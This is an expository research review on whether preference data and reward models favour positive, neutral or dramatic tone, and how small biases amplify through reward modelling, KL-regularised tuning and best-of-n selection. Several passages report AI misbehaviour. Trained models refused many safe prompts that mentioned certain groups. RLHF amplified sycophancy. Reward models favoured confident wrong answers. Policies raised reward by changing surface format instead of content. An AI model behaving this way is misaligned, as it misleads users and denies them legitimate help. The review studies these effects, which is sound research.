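The true preference may be stronger than the measured one. The average text in this part of the analysis was over 900 characters long, which suggests that Oprea and Bâra measured whole conversations, not just the final replies. The two versions of a conversation are identical until the last reply, so the shared text could hide most of a clear difference in tone between the final replies.

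Sentiment scores can also fail to capture what the rater was responding to. In one pair from the dataset, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The rejected reply is glad that the user is enjoying the alcohol and asks how they feel without it. The chosen reply suggests that the user may be drinking to cope with stress, and recommends deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The rejected reply is more cheerful, while the chosen one gently raises a problem. A reward model that learned from this pair to favour either cheerful or gloomy text would have learned the wrong preference.

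### Looking for alarm, feature by feature

Movva and colleagues identified the properties people prefer from the data, whereas the studies described so far chose a property such as sentiment in advance and checked whether people preferred it. For each of seven preference datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length stayed the same. They left out most questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the results mainly concern advice, opinion and creative writing.

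Several of the features involve emotion, criticism or caution.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out social criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
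| PRISM | Formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | General emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Emotionally charged language about the user's behaviour or situation | +2 |
| Reddit | Cautionary or corrective advice | 0 |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |

The effects of a few points may be noise, but the larger ones mostly favour calm or optimistic answers. The Community Alignment result is the most relevant to bad news, because it concerns what an answer covers as well as how it sounds. But annotators may have been responding more to relevance than to optimism. They also marked down answers that mentioned environmental sustainability, by 34 points. Movva and colleagues traced this to answers that raised the subject unasked, for example in reply to a request for formal outfits. Answers that criticised society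 may have lost for the same reason. An unrequested list of dangers probably would too, but that wouldn't show how people judge a warning they need.

The researchers also chose some general features and had a language model look for them in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. One was a critical stance that emphasises harms and negative consequences, which is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring a preference for negative content. Community Alignment annotators disliked it, but Reddit users liked it. The Reddit data consists of votes on comments written by people, and most voters did not ask the original question. People may enjoy harsh advice more when it is given to someone else. If so, developers who train on forum votes have more reason to worry about negativity than those who ask users to judge answers to their own questions.

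Voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured an informal, expressive style with jokes, exclamations and emoji. But in PRISM, a dataset that recruited people from many backgrounds and encouraged them to discuss contentious subjects, the same style had the largest negative effect of all the general features. The difference in topics may be one reason, since a joke that improves an answer to a casual question could ruin an answer about abortion.

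Emotion also seems to matter less overall than formatting and length. Findeis and colleagues scored 40 traits on their 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, using a scale from −1 to 1 that combines how often two answers differ in a trait with how consistently voters favour it. Structured formatting scored highest at 0.17, followed by wordiness at 0.16. Emotion, optimism, enthusiasm and reinforcing the user's anger were not among the five most rewarded or five most penalised traits, so their scores must lie between −0.03 and 0.10. A trait that voters strongly favour can still score low if few pairs differ in it, and about five in six of the answers that Caoui examined had a neutral tone.

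None of the features that Movva and colleagues found in the seven datasets describes alarm or suspense. Their method kept at most 32 features per dataset, so it could have missed a rare one. Chatbots may also rarely give both an alarming answer and a calm one to the same prompt, in which case raters had little chance to show a preference between them.

Raters may also mark down warnings because they are often hedged, saying that a mole might be dangerous or that two medicines could interact. Chatbot Arena voters penalised cautious framing heavily, and Caoui found that a tentative answer would lose to a neutral one about 55% of the time. If voters dislike the hedging more than the bad news, training on their choices could discourage careful warnings but not confident, overstated ones.

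### Why raters may choose differently from news readers

A rater has usually asked for something and is judging whether the answer provides it, while a news reader often chooses what to look at with no particular question in mind. In Community Alignment, answering directly with practical suggestions raised an answer's chance of winning by 36 points, three times the effect of optimism. Annotators who explained their choices in writing praised things like useful booking tips or a list that made a cycling route easier to follow. People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, but these reasons have little in common with the curiosity that makes someone click on a headline.

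When a chatbot is dismissive or sarcastic, its target is usually the person rating the answer, whereas a reader can enjoy a furious column because the fury is aimed at someone else. This may explain much of the dislike of negative tone, and it is another reason not to assume that people would also dislike an answer that reported bad news kindly.

Instructions matter too, although it is hard to tell how much. Chatbot Arena's voters follow no guidelines and penalise refusals. Anthropic's annotators judged harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and were 14 points less likely to prefer an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request. Guidelines that discourage harm could plausibly make annotators wary of frightening or inflammatory text, but could also make them favour answers with more warnings, because warnings look responsible. The two groups saw different prompts and models, however,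 so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

Style may influence expert raters less than non-experts. Findeis and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. Both groups favoured longer answers, but the preference was stronger among non-experts (0.37) than among experts (0.30 to 0.32). Nobody has reported the same comparison for alarming answers. If the pattern held there too, reward models trained on expert judgments would inherit less of any bias towards alarm than those trained on non-expert judgments.

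Raters like answers that agree with them, a tendency that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2023. This could push a reward model either toward or away from negativity and drama. Most people probably hope to hear that their plan is sound or their headache is nothing serious, so for them agreement means reassurance. But someone who already believes that a neighbour is poisoning their dog may prefer an answer that takes the suspicion seriously. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to match the user's mood, and its scores would look neutral on average while favouring alarming answers for users who were already alarmed.

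People may also prefer text that feels familiar, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues called typicality bias in 2025. People expect calm answers to most questions, such as how to make pasta sauce, so this bias should usually favour calm answers over dramatic ones. It would favour alarming answers where people expect alarm, as in advice about chest pain or online scams.

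## How reward models score emotional words and tone

Raters mostly favour friendly answers, so a reward model that learned tone from them should favour positive text too. This is easier to check than human psychology because anyone with a copy of a reward model can score any answer with it. In the most thorough check so far, which used one-word answers, reward models gave high scores to pleasant words when the question asked for something good and to grim words when it asked for something bad. They showed little sign of a general preference for negativity.

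### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Each language model has a fixed list of tokens, including whole words, word fragments, punctuation marks and emoji, so Christian and colleagues (2025) could score every token on the list. They tested ten open reward models, nine from the top twenty on the public leaderboard RewardBench and one smaller model. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with every token in turn as the answer. Each model built on Gemma scored about 256,000 answers, and each one built on Llama scored about 128,000.

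"LOVE", in capitals, scored highest in seven of the ten models. The rest of the ranking varied more, even between two small models from the same developer. The Gemma-based one also gave high scores to "felicity", "wonder", "bliss" and "sonder", a coined word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest and gave high scores to "imagination" and "opportunity".

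The Gemma-based model gave some of its lowest scores to "murderers", "massacres" and "Hitler", along with slurs and swear words. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of computer code, such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suspect that the first pattern comes from training against harmful answers and the second from training for helpful ones.

High scores were also more spread out than low ones. In the small Gemma-based model, "love" scored about seven standard deviations above the average token, while "murderous" scored only about three below it. Much of this is probably because few words are good answers to the question and nearly all the others are wrong.

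### Good words and bad words

To measure sentiment, the researchers used two word lists compiled by human experts. AFINN-111 rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and Bing labels them positive or negative. The reward models gave higher scores to the positive words on both lists, as one would expect when the question asks for the greatest thing ever.

A more informative result concerns how sharply the scores changed with sentiment. The researchers fitted one straight line to the positive words and another to the negative ones:

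score = a + b × sentiment

The slope, b, is the number of points a word gains for each step up the sentiment scale. Suppose, as an invented example, that b is 0.5 for positive words and 0.2 for negative ones, so that the reward model separates positive words more sharply than negative ones. A word rated 5 would then score 2 points more than a word rated 1, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters would choose it 88% of the time. A word rated −1 would score 0.8 points more than a word rated −5, and the predicted rate would be only 69%.

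Christian and colleagues found this pattern in most of the models. They then changed "greatest" to "best" and to "worst".

| Question asks for | Words with higher scores | Words with the steeper slope | Models that show this slope pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing ever | Positive | Positive | 8 of 10 |
| The best thing ever | Positive | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | Negative | Negative, on average | 5 of 10 |

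The results for "greatest" and "best" can't fairly be compared with human negativity bias, although they look like its reverse. Rozin and Royzman argued that people distinguish bad things more finely than good ones, but someone looking for the greatest thing ever has no reason to care whether "murder" is a worse answer than "theft", because both are wrong. People might well produce the same pattern if they had to score the same words.

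Christian and colleagues compare the effect of the question to an experiment on human choice that Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky described in 1993. People chose between a plain holiday and one with striking attractions and equally striking drawbacks. They tended to pick the striking one both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. A question draws attention to good or bad features depending on which it asks about.

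The results for "best" and "worst" suggest that the models may lean slightly towards the positive. If only relevance to the question mattered, "worst" should have reversed the pattern in about eight or nine of the ten models, but it did so in only five. This evidence is suggestive at most, because ten models are a small sample and several of them share a developer and training data.

The reward models had no general aversion to grim words. To find the words whose scores depended most on the question, the researchers subtracted each word's score as the worst thing ever from its score as the best thing ever. "Joy" and "happiness" were at the positive end, along with "pizza" and "bacon" in two models. "War", "slavery" and "genocide" were at the negative end, and "cancer" was the most extreme word in three models. "Cancer" is a reasonable answer for the worst thing ever, so a high score for it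 there is not skew.

### Asking which answer is better

Christian and colleagues suggest that these results may arise partly because developers usually ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse. This could lead reward models to distinguish finely among good answers but only coarsely among bad ones, which would be a weakness in a system meant to discourage harmful text.

In principle, asking raters which of two answers is better should give the same result as asking which is worse. A rater who picks A as better has also picked B as worse, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two statements as identical. The wording matters only if people answer the two questions inconsistently, as they did with the holidays.

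If raters behave that way with chatbots, they could pick a vivid answer with obvious strengths and faults over a bland one both when asked which is better and when asked which is worse. Asking which is better would then favour drama for reasons unrelated to negativity bias. Testing this would require pairs that raters had judged under both questions.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. In the harmlessness portion, about 27% of the dataset, annotators had to pick the more harmful of two replies. Reward models trained on this portion might therefore distinguish more finely among bad answers.

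However, the replies were often poor. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 conversations that ended with the reply annotators had rated less harmful. They still judged 43.7% of these conversations harmful; annotators had preferred those replies because the alternatives were even worse. In another 44.5%, the chatbot had failed, for example by not understanding the question. Only 11.8% contained a proper refusal or a useful explanation. A reward model could learn from this data that an empty answer is better than a nasty one, but it would learn little about how to discuss something unpleasant well.

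### Comparison with people's rankings

To see how closely reward models match human values, Christian and colleagues compared the models' scores with human choices on EloEverything. The website shows visitors two items from Wikipedia, which can be things, people or ideas, and asks which they rank higher. The data covered 7,530 items and about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. The researchers gave the reward models a similar question, "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?", and had the models score each item as an answer.

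Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The average tau between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, so the two put a random pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time. Reward models agreed more with one another, with a tau of 0.55.

The reward models agreed with people least about bad things. Among the 100 items that people ranked highest, the models put about 60% of pairs in the same order as people did (tau = 0.19). Among the 100 that people ranked lowest, the figure was 54% (tau = 0.08), barely better than chance. People ranked the Holocaust last, while most of the models ranked it considerably higher. This fits the finding that the models distinguish poorly among bad things, although the question again asked only for the greatest thing.

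The reward models also ranked feelings higher than people did, though the emotions they favoured were warm ones. Five of the ten models ranked "unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. People ranked the universe first, but its average rank across the models was 320th. People also ranked gravity, breathing and computers higher than the models did. Some of this difference may arise because the website's visitors saw pictures, answered a vaguer question and were probably not typical of the public.

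Common English words also scored higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words tend to be more common, so the researchers adjusted for sentiment. The effect then appeared in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the base models, which learn to predict common words. It could slightly lower the scores of dramatic language, because lurid words such as "carnage" are rarer than plain ones such as "death".

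### Evasive answers to unpleasant questions

Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer, so for longer answers Christian and colleagues used a search that starts with some text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. They ran it on the small Gemma-based model. The results were mostly ungrammatical, but answers that called the question subjective scored well whether the question asked for the "best" or the "worst", especially the "worst". The researchers think this may reflect a general avoidance of negative content, even when the question calls for it.

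The highest-scoring answers to the "worst" question also generally scored lower than those to the "best" question. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

### Words that name minority groups

Several reward models gave very low scores to words for gay people, Black people and Jews. People on EloEverything ranked "Black people" around 203rd out of 7,530 items, while the average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. In the search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both "greatest" and "worst". A model that only rated the group as bad should have scored the word highly as an answer to "worst". The low scores on both questions suggest the model penalised any mention of the group.

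Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is the cause. People who try to provoke a chatbot into bigotry often name minority groups, so these names appear disproportionately in conversations with bad replies. Chehbouni and colleagues' audit supports this explanation. In HH-RLHF, "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness portion, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness portion.

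Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small language models on the data with DPO. Trained on the full dataset, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. They then removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and trained the models again. Refusals of safe prompts fell for almost every group they tested. However, the GPT-2 model's refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, so weaker safety training in general may explain part of the improvement.

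Identity can affect the scores of longer answers too. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses with a newer reward model while changing only the demographic group in the prompt. The scores were systematically higher when the prompt named a white or male person. This gap alone would not change which answer to a given prompt scores highest.

The same process could affect grim subjects. If "overdose" and "suicide" appear mostly in conversations where raters marked replies down, a reward model may learn to penalise the words themselves. Its scores would then seem to favour cheerful text, when they would actually be penalising certain topics. A necessary warning about an overdose could lose points for using the word.

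### What reward models take from their base models

Christian and colleagues (2026) traced differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to their base models. They used 54 versions of a question that asks for a one-word answer, half about good things and half about bad. They compared words for "agency", such as freedom, success and skill, with words for "communion", such as love, family and friendship. For questions about good things, the ten highest-scoring tokens from the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. Those from the Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

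The researchers also compared the underlying language models, instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues used the reward models they had trained to test how much preference data it takes to overcome such a leaning. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. More data reduced the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

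A reward model built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and training on 106,000 pairs did not close the gap between it and the others. Two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve much of the base model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings.

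Many preference datasets, including HelpSteer3-Preference, are smaller than this. A reward model trained only on a dataset of that size would probably keep much of what it inherited. If it inherited a preference for alarming text, replacing the raters might not reduce that preference much.

Christian and colleagues did not test for a preference for alarming language, and their method could miss one. Comparing Llama with Gemma reveals only how the two model families differ, so it would not detect a preference for drama that both had learned from the same kinds of news and fiction.

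The 2025 study suggests that base models can sort emotional words without help from raters. Its appendix examines how likely various Gemma models are to give each word as the best thing ever and as the worst. In the largest base model, with 27 billion parameters, the words most strongly tilted towards "best" included "happiness", "sunshine" and "smiles", and those most strongly tilted towards "worst" included "genocide", "cruelty" and "anguish". Some of the pattern in the reward models' scores may therefore exist before raters compare any answers.

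### From single words to whole answers

One-word answers reveal little about drama. A reward model's score for "storm" as the greatest thing ever doesn't show whether it would score a tense story about a child lost in a storm higher than a calmer one. Sentiment lists also can't separate a preference for intensity from one for happiness. The high score for "LOVE" in capitals may reflect a preference for intensity, but it might equally reflect how headings and slogans look in the training data.

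Medical advice presents a similar problem. "Fatal" may be the most important word in a warning about mixing an opioid with a sedative, even though it is a terrible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues say they did not formally test whether their findings about framing hold for longer answers.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied how a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored whole conversations from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the conversations for 19 features, including positive sentiment, and the study estimated how much each feature added to the score. Positive sentiment had one of the five largest effects. Harmlessness had the largest, at 2.09 points on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2.

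The project had also released a version of the model from before its training on HH-RLHF. Comparing the two versions helps to separate the effect of the preference data from that of the base model. Revel and colleagues list positive sentiment among the traits that the later version rewarded more strongly. This is some evidence that human choices taught the model to favour positive text, but their list also includes eloquence, whose effect on the score fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

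Another experiment came close to testing tone while keeping the content fixed. A language model reworded about 1,600 pairs of texts, changing their style but not their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the original human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that it would switch to the rejected text rose by 13% when the rewording made the preferred text less positive, and by a similar amount when it made the rejected text more positive. Positive wording therefore had a small influence of its own, at least in this older model. The experiment did not vary alarm or suspense.

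Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) found a slight pressure towards neutral wording in summaries. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, they estimated how the reward model and the KL penalty each affected emotional words during tuning. They attributed 58% of the reward model's influence on these words to discouraging them and 42% to encouraging them. For the KL penalty, the split was 82% to 18%. The KL result is puzzling because the penalty should pull the policy back towards the reference model, whose summaries were more emotional. The method may not be measuring what it is meant to, so the 58–42 split is weak evidence.

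Reward models may also mishandle warnings because they favor certainty, a bias that has little to do with emotion. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions about facts and reasoning. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it expressed doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. If the same holds for medical advice, "This mole is cancer" could outscore "This mole could be cancer, so ask a doctor to check it". "This mole is harmless" would get the same advantage, so this bias could encourage false reassurance as easily as false alarm.

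## How a small skew in the data grows in training

Most of the tone preferences that researchers have found are slight. One negative word in a headline, for example, corresponds to a preference split of only about 50.6 to 49.4. A preference this small could still matter if training enlarged it, which can happen when a reward model learns from preference pairs and again when tuning pushes the policy towards high scores. Experiments have shown that small skews can grow at both stages, but they tested lists, bold text, jargon and keywords rather than drama.

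### From preference pairs to the reward model

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They first trained a reward model on a dataset from which they had removed every example containing a list. On 200 pairs of answers that differed only in list formatting, it scored the version with the list higher 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without one. They did the same for bold text.

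| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.7% | 77.5% | 88% |

In a dataset of this size, 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. These few pairs had a large effect because nothing else in the data contradicted them. The answers in each added pair differed only in the list, and the one with the list always won. Raters with a mild taste for drama would produce a much weaker pattern, since they would often choose the calm answer and the two answers would differ in many other ways. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to a consistent pattern, but it does not estimate how many choices in favor of drama would have the same effect.

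*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested whether a skew grows in reward models whose training data nobody had deliberately altered. To isolate a feature such as jargon, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

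Averaged across the five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward models'. The results differed widely between features. The reward models' strong preference for lists mostly matched people's, while for jargon and vagueness the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon was less popular with the people who judged the isolated pairs. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Another possible reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, which the isolated pairs removed.

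Some of this apparent growth comes from measuring the skew by win rate. Raters vary from one judgment to the next, but a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If raters choose jargon 54.4% of the time, the bonus that best fits their choices is about 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would score the answer with jargon higher in 100% of otherwise identical pairs, without having exaggerated the raters' preference. The win rates for lists likewise show how consistent a preference is, but tuning with a KL penalty also depends on how large the difference in scores is.

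A skew in the data can also shrink or reverse in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that rare but strong dislikes can outweigh frequent mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the more dramatic answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the drama is grotesque. They choose drama about 54% of the time overall. But the score differences that fit these choices are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, which average about −0.09, so the reward model would score dramatic answers slightly lower on average even though raters chose them more often.

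A minority of raters could also produce a skew. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If strained raters made a fifth of the judgments, and strain raised their preference for such replies by 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53 to 47. This shift would add about 0.12 to the score of a validating reply. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove it, because the errors all favor validating replies. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in a real system.

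*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also tried to correct the reward models with counterexamples. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs taught the reward models that an answer could have the feature and still lose. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in the models' scores on a standard benchmark. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models had not been overvaluing those features and the new examples overcorrected. A similar correction for drama could also go too far and teach reward models to penalise necessary warnings.

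### From the reward model to the policy

Tuning rewards the policy for high scores and charges it for moving away from the reference model, so it is possible to work out which policy would strike the best balance. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, let π_ref(y) be the reference model's probability, and let r(y) be the reward. The quantity to maximise is

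Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β ln[exp(r(y)/β)], the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z. The second term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are identical. The ideal policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same result and notes that every answer the reference model might give keeps some probability.

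Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are dramatic, and the reward model adds 0.2 to an answer's score for being dramatic. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the weight of each dramatic answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. The dramatic answers then have a total weight of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the calm ones, so their share rises to about 45%. If the reward model instead subtracted 0.2, the multiplier would be about 0.14 and their share would fall to about 1.5%.

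| β | Dramatic share with a bonus of 0.2 | Dramatic share with a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.2% |

The same mechanism can therefore produce melodrama or blandness, depending on which scores slightly higher. At low values of β, the outputs become nearly uniform in tone either way. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper from the ICLR machine learning conference, shows that a weak penalty tends to make the ideal policy itself concentrate on a narrow range of answers. A better training algorithm would not prevent this, because narrow output is then the best solution to the objective.

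A reward model would learn a bonus of 0.2 from raters who chose the dramatic answer 55 times in 100. More generally, if raters choose the dramatic answer with probability p and the reward model learns this preference exactly, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a dramatic answer by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). With β at 0.1, a 60–40 preference would raise the dramatic share from 10% to about 87%, while a 50.6% preference would raise it only to about 12%.

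These figures depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score and β by ten would leave the ideal policy unchanged, so a β of 0.1 can be a weak penalty with one reward model and a strong one with another. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and a starting value of 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but those settings alone do not determine how much a given bonus would change the policy. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, and Shapira and colleagues warn that this could change the size of the effect.

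The effect also depends on how common drama is in the reference model's answers. If only 1% of them were dramatic, the same bonus of 0.2 at a β of 0.1 would raise that share to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues show that a behaviour the reference model almost always or almost never displays has little room to change. A drama bonus should therefore have more effect on short stories, where some drama is common, than on instructions for a spreadsheet.

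The average bonus doesn't always determine whether training makes the policy more or less dramatic. Suppose the reward model gives nine in ten dramatic answers a penalty of 0.1 and the tenth, a brilliant one, a bonus of 0.4. The average is then a penalty of 0.05. With β at 0.5, the dramatic share falls from 10% to 9.6%. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 39%, and nearly all of those dramatic answers are like the brilliant one. A reward model that penalizes most dramatic writing could therefore still make the policy more dramatic if a few such answers score very highly.

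### The pull towards typical answers

Raters' liking for familiar text works in the other direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, estimated it from 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct. Annotators gave higher helpfulness ratings to the answers that a base model found more probable. If the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's reference probability, the ideal policy becomes

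π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

where r_true is the part of the reward that reflects real usefulness. The exponent makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. If α equals β, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

This pull could cancel a preference for drama. If a prompt had two possible answers, a calm one with a probability of 90% and a dramatic one with 10%, a drama bonus of 0.2 at a β of 0.1 would raise the dramatic answer to 45%. With the same bonus and α also at 0.1, the dramatic answer would instead fall from 10% to about 8%. The fitted values of α were 0.57 and 0.65, but they refer to the average log-probability per token, so they cannot be used directly in a formula for whole answers. They do suggest that tuning is likely to produce bland answers wherever calm answers are usual.

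### Repeated rounds of tuning

Developers often tune a policy in several rounds, and in each round it writes new answers for the reward model to score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared this approach with a single pass of DPO, using a reward model that favoured bold text and lists. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy used these formats about as much as a policy trained in a single pass on all 60,000. After further rounds, it used them much more. PPO also led to more use of these formats than single-pass DPO.

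The researchers updated the reference model after every round, which helps to explain the growth. Each round then penalizes the policy only for moving away from the previous round's version, so the same bonus can raise the dramatic share again. In the ideal case, a drama bonus of 0.2 at a β of 0.1 would raise that share from 10% to 45% in the first round, 86% in the second and 98% in the third. Keeping the original reference model would hold it at 45%.

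Zhang, Xiong and colleagues point out that a policy can gain reward more easily by changing an answer's format than by improving its content. It is also easier to add an ominous opening line than to build suspense over a whole story, so tuning might spread superficial signs of drama sooner than drama itself.

### Best-of-n selection

A reward model can change what users see without any tuning. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. If every dramatic answer scored even slightly higher than every calm one, and 10% of the policy's answers were dramatic, the system would return a dramatic answer whenever at least one of the n was dramatic. With 16 answers, that would happen about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16).

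In practice, answers also differ in quality, so a small bonus for drama seldom determines which one scores highest. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and drama added 0.2, best-of-16 would raise the dramatic share only from 10% to about 13%. Best-of-n therefore amplifies a skew less than heavy tuning does when the skew is small compared with the other differences between answers.

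Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n to check that the direction of a reward model's preference predicts how behaviour changes. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing replies higher scores on average. Selecting from more answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A reward model's preference about tone could also vary between prompts, so a model with no overall preference for drama might still make ghost stories more lurid and medical advice flatter.

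### When a feature comes with quality

Training can spread a feature even if the raters don't like it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 stood in for the raters and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. But between answers with similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

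The word "AI" still got into the preference data because it tended to appear in the better answers. In 41.21% of pairs only the chosen answer contained it, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human judges produced a similar imbalance. A preference pair records which answer was chosen but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word itself. In new pairs with similar content, it gave the answer containing "AI" a higher score 76.9% of the time.

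Before tuning, 19.4% of the policy's answers to test prompts contained the word. After tuning with PPO or DPO, nearly all did. Best-of-16 selection raised the rate from 20% to 60%. When the researchers made the answers containing the word only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 still raised the rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two groups were almost equal in quality, the rate did not rise.

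Replacing the reward model did not stop the word from becoming more common. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. Best-of-n selection still increased its use, because the reward models correctly picked the better answers, and those contained the word. Biased data could also affect an ordinary policy in which the word was not linked to quality. Tuning two small models with a reward model trained on the biased pairs raised the word's rate from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

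Tone is at least as likely as a keyword to correlate with quality. A language model may have learned vivid prose largely from good reporters and novelists, so its more dramatic answers might also be more specific and better constructed. Raters who chose those answers for their detail would then train the reward model to score drama highly. The correlation could equally favour cheerfulness, since Arena suspects that better chatbot answers also tend to sound more positive. Hahm and colleagues created their correlation deliberately and leave open whether such correlations arise in normal training. Testing this for tone would require measuring how drama and quality correlate in the policy's own answers, as well as asking what raters like.

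Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models designed to resist this kind of error, but the models gave only partial protection. With two of them, the word's frequency peaked at 59% and 67% instead of reaching 100%, though the answers also improved much less.

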